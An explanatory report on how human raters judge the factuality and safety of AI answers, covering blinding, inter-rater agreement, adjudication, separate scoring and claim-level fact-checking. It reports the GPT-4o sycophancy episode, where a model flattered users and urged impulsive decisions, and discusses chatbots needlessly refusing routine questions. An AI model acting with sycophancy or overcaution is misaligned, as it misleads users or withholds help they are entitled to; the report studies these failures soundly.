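# How human raters judge the factuality and safety of AI answers: blinding, expert review, agreement and adjudication

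## What human raters do in an AI evaluation

In a human evaluation of an AI system, people known as raters or annotators read and judge what the system produced. They work from a rubric, which sets out the criteria and defines each label. A rater might mark a chatbot's answer as accurate or inaccurate, score its helpfulness from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two answers. The unit that gets one label is called an item. It can be a whole answer, a pair of answers, or a single claim, meaning one statement that can be checked by itself.

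Much AI testing now runs without people. A program can mark a multiple-choice exam, and an automated grader (an AI model that rates outputs in place of a person) can rate thousands of answers overnight. Human ratings are still needed because someone has to check whether the automated grader is right, and exam marks reveal little about the long, free-form answers that people read. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) made this case for medicine in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*. They had clinicians rate long answers to consumers' health questions, some about medicines, for agreement with scientific consensus, possible harm, completeness and bias.

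### What the labels are for

The most familiar use of human raters is comparing systems. In *Four general-purpose large language models*, a study of chatbot advice on knee replacement, three knee surgeons each scored the answers that four assistants gave to 20 questions, 80 answers in all. The surgeons worked separately and did not know which assistant had written which answer. They used 13 five-point scales, and the study averaged their scores.

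Companies also use labels to decide whether a product is ready. *Optimizing the role of human evaluation in LLM-based spoken document summarization systems* (Kroll and Kraus, 2024) describes two evaluations that a large US technology company ran before releasing new features. In one, 65 employees compared two versions of an AI summarizer by rating their summaries of 35 business meetings.

Labels also feed into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's choices between answers to train a scoring model, then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly, so rating mistakes end up in the chatbot's behaviour. Researchers also use labels to check automated graders. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), 52 people gave 549 ratings using the same five-point rubric as the automated grader. Their ratings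 averaged 4.01, while the grader's averaged 3.75.

How accurate the labels need to be depends on how they will be used. A rater who misses half of all errors, whichever assistant made them, can still rank two assistants correctly. But both assistants' measured error rates will be half their true rates, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to release either.

### One answer, from sampling to score

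*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) gives an unusually full record of how chatbot answers to medical questions were labeled. In one question, a parent asks whether supplements would help their 14-year-old daughter, who has cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that makes it hard to absorb food. She takes enzymes but is not gaining weight. In the part of its reply about diet, the chatbot says that typical calorie needs are 200–300% of the standard amount, that Ensure and Boost shakes are sugar-free, and that Glucerna is one of the formulas made for cystic fibrosis.

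**Sampling.** The reply was one of 541 in the study, from three AI models. An AI model drafted the "parent's" questions, and a researcher picked those that seemed realistic. For 140 of the replies, the researchers used a prompt designed to insert a factual error. This gives raters plenty of errors to find, but the share of bad answers in the sample doesn't show how often patients get them in daily use. For *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), researchers picked 60 outputs to cover short, medium and long passages and other features of the conversation. Choosing outputs this way ensures that less common kinds are included, though a random sample is better for estimating how often something happens.

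Twenty first-pass raters took part, a mix of medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers. In their guidelines, they were told to imagine a patient or parent as the reader. They were also told that most passages would probably be accurate and that they did not have to look up the chatbot's references. Instructions like these affect the labels, since a rater who does not have to check a citation can reasonably accept a fake one.

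Each rater first judged the whole reply on a three-point scale, then went through it section by section. Most replies had at least two raters. Raters need to work separately, because two people who confer give something closer to one judgment than two. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) used a strict form of independent rating, in which two raters labelled the same 900 AI outputs in different orders, with the model version hidden.

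**Comparing the ratings.** Cecil and Freedman's raters were unanimous on 77% of the 1,741 sections that had several raters and contained a claim. They split on the other 402. A comparison of this kind should have consequences, and in *Misinformation Without Triggers* it did. The two raters matched on 99.4% of labels for which capital city an answer gave, but on only 52.5% of labels for whether a longer text was responsive. The researchers therefore reported no result that depended on the second label. (Researchers usually also correct such percentages for matches that random labelling would produce.)

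**Adjudication** turns conflicting ratings into one recorded label. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to new reviewers, including many that the first-pass raters had passed but an automated grader, GPT-5, had flagged. One of the 834 was the diet advice, which GPT-5 had flagged. A medical expert and a fact-checker each recorded a major error in it.

The two agreed on the label but disagreed about how many calories children with the disease need, a number that a worried parent might well act on. The fact-checker cited a children's hospital document, according to which many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more calories than their peers, and concluded that the chatbot had overstated the amount. The medical expert wrote that many children need two to three times the usual intake, roughly what the chatbot had said. The expert accepted most of the other objections.

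The final entry records only that the section contains an error. This entry is the reference label, against which a system or an automated grader is scored.

An AI grader's score can depend heavily on which human judgments are used as the reference. Cecil and Freedman first scored GPT-5 only against sections where the first-pass raters had been unanimous. Just 2% of the sections GPT-5 had flagged counted as real errors, which would make it useless. When they added the medical experts' rulings to the reference, the figure rose to 90%, though GPT-5's judgments hadn't changed. The 90% is a little generous because GPT-5's objections had helped determine which sections the experts reviewed. Fresh runs of the same grader scored around 82%.

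### Why agreement is not accuracy

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent ratings of the same item give the same label. Validity is the extent to which labels capture what they are supposed to measure. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes reliability as whether a measurement can be repeated and validity as whether it is correct.

For a plain true-or-false question, labels need some reliability to be valid, because if two raters give opposite labels to the same claim, one of them is wrong. But raters can also agree and be wrong, as the medical study shows. Its first-pass raters were unanimous on 1,339 sections, and in all but six of those they agreed that there was no error. Many projects would have accepted those labels as final. Yet the human raters had missed the error in the diet advice and many others. Measured against the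 reference that included the medical experts' rulings, an individual first-pass rater caught only about a fifth of the errors.

Some of that gap arises because the later reviewers counted bad citations as errors, while the first-pass raters were not required to check citations. The later reviewers also read the objections before choosing a final label, and a persuasive objection can sway people even when it is wrong. But suggestion probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the medical experts found an error in 65% of their initial reviews, when they knew somebody had raised an objection but had not yet read it.

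Raters can make the same mistakes for the same reasons. Harvey and colleagues point to flawed assumptions that raters share and to vague instructions that everyone misreads in the same way. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, add that people tend to mistake fluent text for true text. Chatbots write fluently whether or not they are right, so a second rater with the same weakness adds little protection. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of raters who steadily prefer longer answers, which would make their ratings consistent even where length has nothing to do with correctness.

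Researchers usually measure reliability by comparing different raters with one another. Reliability also includes whether a rater is consistent over time, but researchers almost never test this by giving the same rater the same item again some weeks later. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported such a check.

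### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A rater can score a single answer or choose between two. Kroll and Kraus point out that raters use scales differently, so one rater's 4 out of 5 may not mean the same as another's, particularly if nobody has shown them what a 4 looks like. In their meeting study, participants first saw one excellent summary and one poor one so that they could set their own scales. In their second study, of a customer-service chatbot, participants also compared replies from two models side by side, in random order and without the models' names.

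Raters find it easier to choose between two answers than to score each one, and they often agree more when choosing. Both *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) and *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) make this point, but they rely on earlier research for it. With enough comparisons, a rating system like the one used in chess can turn these choices into a ranking.

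Comparing answers can still be difficult, even for qualified people. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports high rates of inconsistency when such people judged complex, high-quality answers. Some of the inconsistency was circular, meaning that a person preferred the first answer to the second and the second to the third, but did not prefer the first to the third.

The larger limitation is that a comparison only shows which answer is better relative to the other, so if two assistants both recommend a dangerous dose, one of them still wins. Preferences can help in choosing between two drafts of an email, or between two versions of a chatbot whose accuracy is already established, but they don't measure how many of an assistant's statements about medicines are false. To measure that, raters have to judge each statement on its own.

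### Human evaluation as a measuring instrument

The rating format is one of many decisions that can change the result. *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* (2025) compared six methods and found that both the choice of method and the way researchers carry it out can influence their conclusions. A growing number of researchers conclude from such findings that a human evaluation is a measuring instrument, and that whoever builds one has to design and test it before trusting the results.

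Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument in *Position*. They borrow from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades trying to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy and ideology. In their account, researchers start with a broad idea and narrow it to an explicit definition before they build the instrument, which includes the guidelines, the raters and the rule for combining their labels. They then apply the instrument and check the measurements it produces. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to skip the definition. For example, two well-known tests for stereotyping relied on crowdworkers without a precise definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide whether a true generalization about a group counts as one.

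Harvey and colleagues reach a similar position after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Most of the ten had checked whether a sample of labels seemed right, but had neither documented nor published what they found. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* calls human evaluation "measurement infrastructure" that people must design, validate and monitor. In *Sphere*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a five-question reporting card whose last question is how the evaluation itself was validated.

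These methods cost money. Cecil and Freedman, for example, paid their medical experts $130 an hour. The 2026 review accepts lighter methods for low-stakes jobs such as tuning a chatbot's tone, but Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluations that work "well enough" are no longer adequate once people rely on these systems in earnest. The arguments in this literature rest mostly on examples and principle, and the review says its own framework still needs testing in practice. Better evidence comes from cases like GPT-5's 2% and 90%, where the results changed because the measurement method changed.

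### The running example: 200 claims about medicines

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A health charity wants to know which of two assistants, A and B, makes fewer false statements about medicines. It asks both the same questions, splits the answers into claims and samples 200 of them, 100 from each assistant. These might include the true claim that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug and the false claim that antibiotics shorten a common cold.

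Two raters separately label each of the 200 claims true or false, without knowing which assistant produced it. If their labels differ, an adjudicator decides the final label. The charity uses these final labels as its reference labels and reports the share of each assistant's claims labelled false.

In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the broad idea is whether an assistant is trustworthy about medicines, and the explicit definition is the share of its checkable claims that are false. The instrument is the rubric, the two raters and the rule for settling conflicts. Narrowing the idea this way makes the job manageable but misses omissions. An assistant that never mentions a dangerous drug interaction has made no false claim about it, so the omission will not appear in the 200 labels.

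## Scoring helpfulness, correctness and policy compliance separately

A rater can judge at least three different things about a chatbot's answer. Helpfulness is how well the answer addresses the user's request, how clear it is and whether it gives the user something to act on. Correctness is whether its statements are true. Policy compliance is whether it follows stated rules about content or behaviour. To score helpfulness separately from correctness, raters have to judge it as if the answer's statements were true.

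Policies can be specific. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot for pregnant women in India that they barred from recommending drug brands or giving information about the sex of a fetus. Suppose the health charity in the running example adopts the rule about brands, and a user asks what to take for a cold. The table shows four possible answers.

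| Answer | Helpful? | Correct? | Follows the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask your doctor for antibiotics. They clear up a cold in two or three days if you start early." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Panadol can ease the aches and bring down a fever. It won't make the cold go away sooner." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I'm sorry, I can't discuss medicines. Please speak to a doctor." | No | Nothing to check | Yes |
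| "Paracetamol can ease aches and fever, but it won't shorten the cold. Follow the dose on the packet, and check that your other cold remedies don't contain it too." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A user with no medical knowledge might well prefer the antibiotics answer, which is direct and simple but false. The refusal breaks no rule and makes no false claim about medicines, but it is needless because the policy allows general information. Experts reviewed 17 cases in which Jha and colleagues' chatbot had sent a fixed reply, and found that it had made a similar mistake by refusing a routine question about nutrition.

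Refusals are a particular problem for the charity because it plans to report only the share of claims that are false. An assistant that refused every difficult question would do very well on that measure, so the charity should also report how often each assistant refuses.

If a rater gave each of the three flawed answers 3 out of 5, the developer would see the same score for three unrelated problems. One assistant needs better medical information, another needs to stop naming brands, and the third needs to be less cautious.

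### What an overall score leaves out

Many evaluations nevertheless ask for a single score or preference. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested what such a score captures in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They gathered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four AI models. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. The researchers then estimated how much lower the overall score was when each kind of error was present.

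Refusals lowered the score the most. Factual errors lowered it too, but by much less. (Harmful content was so rare in these tasks that the study can't show how much it would have mattered.)

The raters either didn't mind factual errors much or didn't notice them. The second explanation is probably more important, since nobody had asked the overall raters to look anything up. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found the same thing on a small scale in a fact-check of 50 conversations. Only 12 of the answers contained factual claims, but 9 of those had at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. One user who did catch an error was an expert on Italian comics who kept testing the chatbot until it made something up.

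Researchers can try to work out afterwards what drove people's choices. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimated that more varied citations raised an answer's win rate by 11.7%, while mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered it by 10.1%. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that the reasons for people's choices vary by topic. People asking about computer science cared most about accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, while those asking about the arts gave more weight to engagement and creativity. A system's share of votes therefore depends partly on what people asked.

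These methods find associations, and only with features that researchers chose to measure. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on answers from AI search tools, and explicitly does not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. The users clearly weren't voting at random, but their votes shouldn't be used as a fact-check.

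### Confident writing and the halo effect

Even when raters score each quality separately, their impression of one can affect their score for another. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

Hosking and colleagues found signs that a response's relevance affects how raters judge its facts. They paired some prompts with a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. The swap made these responses less relevant but didn't change their facts, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Raters still marked more factual errors in the swapped responses. The researchers suspect that raters quickly decided a response was bad and then expected to find errors in it.

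They also tested the effect of tone by giving the models a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively and persuasively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers checked the texts for errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
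|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. They had a separate box for factual errors and instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but still marked fewer than a tenth as many errors in those texts as the researchers did.

The researchers' labels are an imperfect standard because the researchers had a hypothesis to test. The cautious texts were also shorter, which helps explain why they contained fewer errors, but length doesn't explain why the crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive texts. The error rates are out of date because today's models make different mistakes from those of 2023, but the raters' tendency to miss errors in assertive texts is more likely to have lasted.

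Trained raters can show a halo effect too, but it is hard to measure. Good essays tend to be both well organized and well written, so scores for the two will rise together even if raters judge each one fairly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, therefore measured the correlation that remained after allowing for each essay's overall quality. For one set of essays, a first calculation put this correlation close to zero among trained human raters. A second, which calibrated the human and AI raters together, gave 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters of the same set. The result can depend on the method, so anyone who reports a halo figure should explain how they calculated it.

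### Different raters and different reliability

The three judgments require different raters and different evidence. Members of the intended audience can usually judge whether an answer would be useful to them from the question and answer alone. Judging correctness takes expertise or time with reliable sources. Raters may also have to score factual accuracy and the quality of the cited sources separately, because an answer can cite respectable sources and still get its facts wrong. Raters judging compliance need the policy and training in how to apply it, including whose standard of harm to use.

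Even good raters can judge wrongly when the written criteria are poor. In one case from *RubricBench* (2026), an AI-written rubric put following the user's literal instructions above safety, which led to the acceptance of content that broke the policy. In the same study, two experienced annotators chose between answers in 100 pairs and were right only 61% of the time when they used AI-written rubrics. An AI grader's accuracy fell from 83% with human-written rubrics to 54% with AI-written ones.

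Raters also agree more about some qualities than others. Jha and colleagues asked three medical professionals to rate 59 of their chatbot's answers for correctness, communication quality and localization (how well the answer suited local users). They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement that random labelling would produce. Kappa was 0.45 for correctness, 0.37 for localization and only 0.14 for communication.

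Those figures are rough, because some pairs of experts shared only about 20 answers. The experts also used a narrow scale, on which small differences can produce a low kappa. On communication, 72% of their scores were within half a point of the other experts' average. Still, an overall score would have combined a moderately reliable judgment with a very unreliable one and hidden the difference in reliability.

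Jha and colleagues say agreement on communication was low because judging tone and clarity is subjective. Medical professionals may also be the wrong people to judge whether an answer is clear to a pregnant woman who knows few medical terms.

*CARE-MI* (2023), a study of Chinese chatbots' advice on maternity and infant care, found a similar pattern. Its three experts had a kappa of 0.755 for correctness and 0.573 for interpretability. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, however, agreed least about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a different agreement statistic, compared with 0.94 for refusals. Checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal. Reliability therefore depends on the raters as well as the quality being rated, so each project has to measure it for each quality with its own raters.

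### Labelling helpfulness and harm separately

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness on a large scale. More than 70 crowdworkers labelled over 330,000 question-and-answer pairs for their dataset, *BeaverTails*. Workers first checked each answer, together with its question, against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked different answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, a detailed recipe for methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness.

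Separate labels can also identify answers that are harmless but unhelpful. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) applied an automated classifier to the answers that BeaverTails workers had considered harmless, and it classified 19% of them as unhelpful.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) compared separate and overall labels in a companion paper, *Safe RLHF*. They had crowdworkers relabel answers from the first round of their project, this time giving only one overall preference. Workers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When the researchers inspected a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

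This is direct evidence for separate scoring, but the effect is modest. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree about half the time, so none of these agreement rates is high. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, workers who ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately agreed only 62.39% of the time on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as Dai and colleagues found for a single overall preference.

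The differences were larger once Ji and colleagues trained models on the labels. They had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with those of the original model. The model trained on separate labels won 85.57% of the comparisons for helpfulness and 82.57% for harmlessness, while a model trained on mixed labels won 65.07% and 68.64%. However, the two models were trained with different algorithms, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports a similar advantage for separate labels, but its models also differed in training method.

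### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks helped push the model towards agreeing with people.

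Before OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update, its standard tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and completed the rollout on April 25. It began reversing the update on April 28 and later called the release the wrong decision. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

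The users' approval was an overall judgment, and it favoured the behaviour that made the model worse. But separate scores alone would not have prevented the mistake, because OpenAI already had separate tests for several abilities and for safety, but none for sycophancy before release. The warning came from testers who used the model and formed a general impression of it. A fixed list of qualities will miss problems nobody anticipated, so it helps to also ask raters an open question about whether anything else is wrong.

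### The case for a single score

There are other reasons to want an overall score. Someone has to decide whether to release a system, and three conflicting scores don't settle that decision. An overall score also lets raters judge an answer as a whole, as users do. A clear answer with one trivial slip may serve users better than a flawless one they can't follow. Finally, every extra scale takes up raters' time and attention.

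Jha and colleagues began with four criteria, but the experts kept noting problems that didn't fit any of them. The team expanded the list to 13 for an AI grader, then found that many of the criteria overlapped, which made disagreements hard to interpret. The version they gave to the experts had eight criteria: six scales and two sets of categories. One of those sets recorded whether the chatbot had been right to refuse or redirect a question.

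Recent comparisons of overall and separate scoring have mixed results. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), Huynh, Shelby and colleagues expected AI graders to agree better with people when both scored separate qualities. They tested two graders on student essays, among other tasks. For one essay question, GPT-4o was closer to the human ranking on four of five separate qualities than on overall quality, while Llama-3.1-70B was closest on overall quality. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), AI graders agreed best with people on a dataset that used a single overall score, and did less well when giving six scores at once.

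These studies measure how well AI graders match people, so they can't show whether people judge more accurately with separate scales. The small gain in agreement that Dai and colleagues reported in 2023 is more relevant to that question, though agreement doesn't measure accuracy either.

### Turning several scores into one decision

Evaluators who need to reach a single decision can score each quality separately and combine the scores at the end. If they collect only an overall score, they can't recover the separate ones from it.

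The simplest method is a weighted average. Each of the four answers about colds gets a 1 for each quality it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The refusal counts as correct because it contains nothing false. With equal weights, all three flawed answers score 0.67. If correctness counts for 60% and the other qualities for 20% each, the antibiotics answer falls to 0.4, while the refusal and the answer that names a brand tie at 0.8. People can see explicit weights and argue about them, but good marks for one quality can make up for bad marks on another, so pleasantness and clarity can partly offset a dangerous error.

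Researchers can also learn the weights from data. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) uses eight specific questions about a conversation. An AI grader answers them, and a trained model predicts a person's overall satisfaction from those answers. Participants used the overall scale very differently from one another, so the model had to adjust to each person. This works well for predicting what users will like. But if users barely penalize factual errors, as in Hosking and colleagues' study, a model trained to match their scores will barely penalize those errors either.

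The main alternative is to set minimum scores for correctness and compliance, and to count helpfulness only when an answer meets both. The antibiotics answer and the brand-name answer would then fail, but the refusal would pass, so the rule also needs a minimum for helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues compared weights with a threshold when training their models. Their weighted version gave each answer a score of

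R − ν × C

where R is its predicted helpfulness, C is its predicted harmfulness and ν is the weight on harm. They tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the middling ones did worse than the threshold method, which makes the model as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit.

An average can look fine even when some answers are dangerous. Dai and colleagues started with a rule that every answer must meet the limit, but fell back on the average because the stricter rule was too hard to enforce in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that even then, their method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will stay within the limit.

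Evaluators can report serious failures alongside the average. Jha and colleagues' chatbot averaged 1.32 for correctness, on a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), but they also reported that two of the 59 answers had serious correctness problems. One treated slow fetal growth as potentially normal without stressing that a doctor should check it. OpenAI adopted a form of threshold after the sycophancy episode, committing to block a release over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even if users like the new model and the only evidence is testers' impressions.

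To avoid tiring raters, evaluators can have them judge one quality at a time across all the answers, in separate sessions, or use different raters for each quality. Hosking and colleagues used different groups, and their results supported that choice. When they also asked the error-checkers for an overall score, those scores followed the listed errors more closely than the scores of people who had not seen the list.

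Giving each question to a separate group of raters stops a rater's answer to one question from affecting their answer to the next. The writing itself can still influence them. The crowdworkers who trusted the assertive texts were already a separate group, and their main job was to look for errors.

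## Dividing an answer into claims and checking each one

An answer about a medicine usually contains several claims, and even a single sentence can mix true ones with false ones. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported only some of the information. Evaluators who want to know how much of an answer is false therefore divide it into claims, look for evidence about each one and label them separately.

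### Extracting the claims

An AI model usually writes the first list of claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a model do this in five steps. It split each sentence into single assertions, replaced pronouns and incomplete names, and restored details of time, cause and comparison. It then added any unstated background that the claim depended on, and checked that the result could be verified.

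A usable claim has to make sense on its own, so "it can harm a baby" becomes "isotretinoin can harm a baby during pregnancy". It also has to be specific enough to look up, make only one assertion, and stay faithful to the answer. If the assistant wrote that a drug may cause headaches, the claim can't be that the drug causes them.

Poor extraction changes the score before anyone has checked a fact. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that an earlier tool had extracted the claim "3.2 is a number". It had also split one remark about Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world. If the remark is true, the assistant gets credit for it four times.

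Splitting an answer into claims can also lose the connection between them. One of Song and colleagues' examples is the statement that a 1968 karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A rater can confirm that he won the title and that he has the reputation without confirming that one led to the other.

People should therefore correct the list, but they won't all do so in the same way. In Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), *VISTA*, three linguistics students separately edited lists that a model had drafted. On average, two students shared 75% of the claims that either had listed. Their labels agreed well, but the researchers could measure this only for matching claims. The health charity in the running example can avoid this problem by settling on one list of claims before its two raters start work.

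### Labelling one sentence

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, include a real patient's question about Accutane, a brand name for the acne drug isotretinoin. The patient wanted to know whether it is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby if she got pregnant. Suppose one of the charity's assistants replies:

"Isotretinoin is an antibiotic that helps the skin renew itself more rapidly, and it can cause severe birth defects if you take it while pregnant."

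The sentence is invented except for the phrase about skin renewal, which comes from GPT-4's answer in the study. The table shows the sentence's three claims checked against the answer physicians wrote to the same question.

| Claim | What the physicians wrote | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin is an antibiotic. | It is a form of vitamin A, not an antibiotic. | Refuted |
| Isotretinoin helps the skin renew itself more rapidly. | Nothing about skin renewal, only that it reduces oil. | Not enough information |
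| Isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects if a woman takes it while pregnant. | The same warning. | Supported |

A rater who could give the sentence only one label would probably mark it false, even though the warning about birth defects is correct and matters most to this patient.

### Choices that change the result

The claim about skin renewal shows why evaluators need a rule about the burden of proof. Min and colleagues counted a claim as "not supported" if Wikipedia either contradicted it or didn't mention it. Under that rule, one of the three claims passes, so the sentence scores 33%. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the opposite rule, under which a claim is accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it. Two of the three claims then pass, for a score of 67%. If the evaluators leave out the claim about skin renewal, the score is one out of two, or 50%.

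Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. The researchers then merged the last two groups under the label "unsupported". About 94% of the claims with that label had no clear evidence against them, so the label doesn't mean that a claim is false.

Lewis and colleagues let raters mark a claim as verifiable, contradicted, lacking evidence, outside the scope of fact-checking (mainly opinions), or an admission that the assistant didn't know. The separate labels make it possible to tell an invented fact from an honest "I don't know", which a two-label system can easily count as the same failure.

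If raters mark every unsupported claim as false, they penalize obscure truths, but accepting any claim they can't disprove lets invented details through, because hardly anyone publishes a refutation of something a chatbot has just made up. The charity reports the share of *checkable* claims that are false, so it should exclude claims with no evidence either way from that share and report how many of them each assistant made.

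Min and colleagues checked claims against Wikipedia only. When they searched the rest of the web for 30 unsupported claims about lesser-known people, they found that 3 were true. Niwa and colleagues instead approved 1,397 web domains in advance, including those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies. They excluded two fact-checking sites because raters might find somebody else's verdict there. Every rater saw the same candidate pages and recorded the passage behind each decision. An approved domain can still contain a poor page, and a drug company isn't a neutral source on its own product. The charity could use the official patient leaflet for each medicine as its first source.

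It is fairest to judge an assistant's claims by what was true on the day it answered. A claim might be true then and false when a rater checks it three months later, for example because a regulator has added a warning to a medicine or withdrawn the medicine. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they recorded the date for which each label was correct.

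Raters often need the full answer to understand a claim, but the answer can also sway them. Niwa and colleagues tested this on AI fact-checkers. One small model marked 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim and the evidence, and 93% when given the question and the full answer as well. The results for two stronger commercial models changed much less. The experiment didn't test people, but the halo effect suggests that they may be swayed too.

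Checking claims this carefully is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid three professional raters a total of about $7.50 per claim, or about $2.50 per label. At that rate, two labels for each of the charity's 200 claims would cost about $1,000.

### Scores per claim and scores per answer

Once raters have labelled the claims, evaluators have to combine the labels. Min and colleagues calculated a score for each answer,

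supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

and then averaged it across answers, leaving out refusals. Evaluators can also count how many answers contain at least one false claim. These two measures can rank systems differently. Suppose two assistants, X and Y, each give ten answers of ten claims.

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Where the false claims are | 5 in each of two answers | 1 in each of five answers |
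| Share of claims that are false | 10% | 5% |
| Share of answers with a false claim | 20% | 50% |

Y makes half as many false claims, but a user is more likely to get an entirely correct answer from X. Which is better depends on whether users rely on single facts or on the whole answer, and on how serious the errors are.

The score per answer also penalizes length. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, while an answer with 40 claims has a 55% chance. An assistant can inflate its score per claim, however, by saying only what is safe and obvious.

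Song and colleagues deal with this by also rewarding answers for how many supported claims they contain. They use three formulas:

P = S ÷ C

R = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

S is the number of supported claims, C is the total number of claims, and K is the median number of claims in answers of that kind. Suppose K is 20. A short answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.60, while a long one with 21 out of 30 scores 0.82, although it contains nine unsupported claims instead of one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the formula favours longer answers. For answers about medicines, it seems unwise to accept more unsupported claims in return for more supported ones.

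### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The current form of claim checking dates largely from FActScore in 2023. Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelance fact-checkers to label the claims. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. Labeling cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also automated it.

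Google DeepMind's SAFE, from 2024, rewrites vague claims so that they stand alone, drops irrelevant ones and checks the rest with Google Search. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE matched human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When 100 of the disagreements were re-examined, SAFE was right in 76. If those 100 were typical, the human label was wrong for about a fifth of all the facts (28% × 76%).

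But that probably overstates the raters' mistakes. Song and colleagues point out that SAFE's developers tested it only on the FActScore biographies. The people who labelled those had to go by Wikipedia, whereas SAFE could search the web. A rater who marked a true fact "not supported" because it was missing from Wikipedia had followed the instructions correctly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that SAFE is the "superhuman" rater its developers call it, and VentureBeat reports that some experts questioned the word.

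SAFE also made mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that another checker agreed with human labels more often than SAFE did. In one case, repetitive search snippets led SAFE to accept the false claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. SAFE ran on GPT-3.5 (*HalluLens*, 2025), so newer models may not make the same errors.

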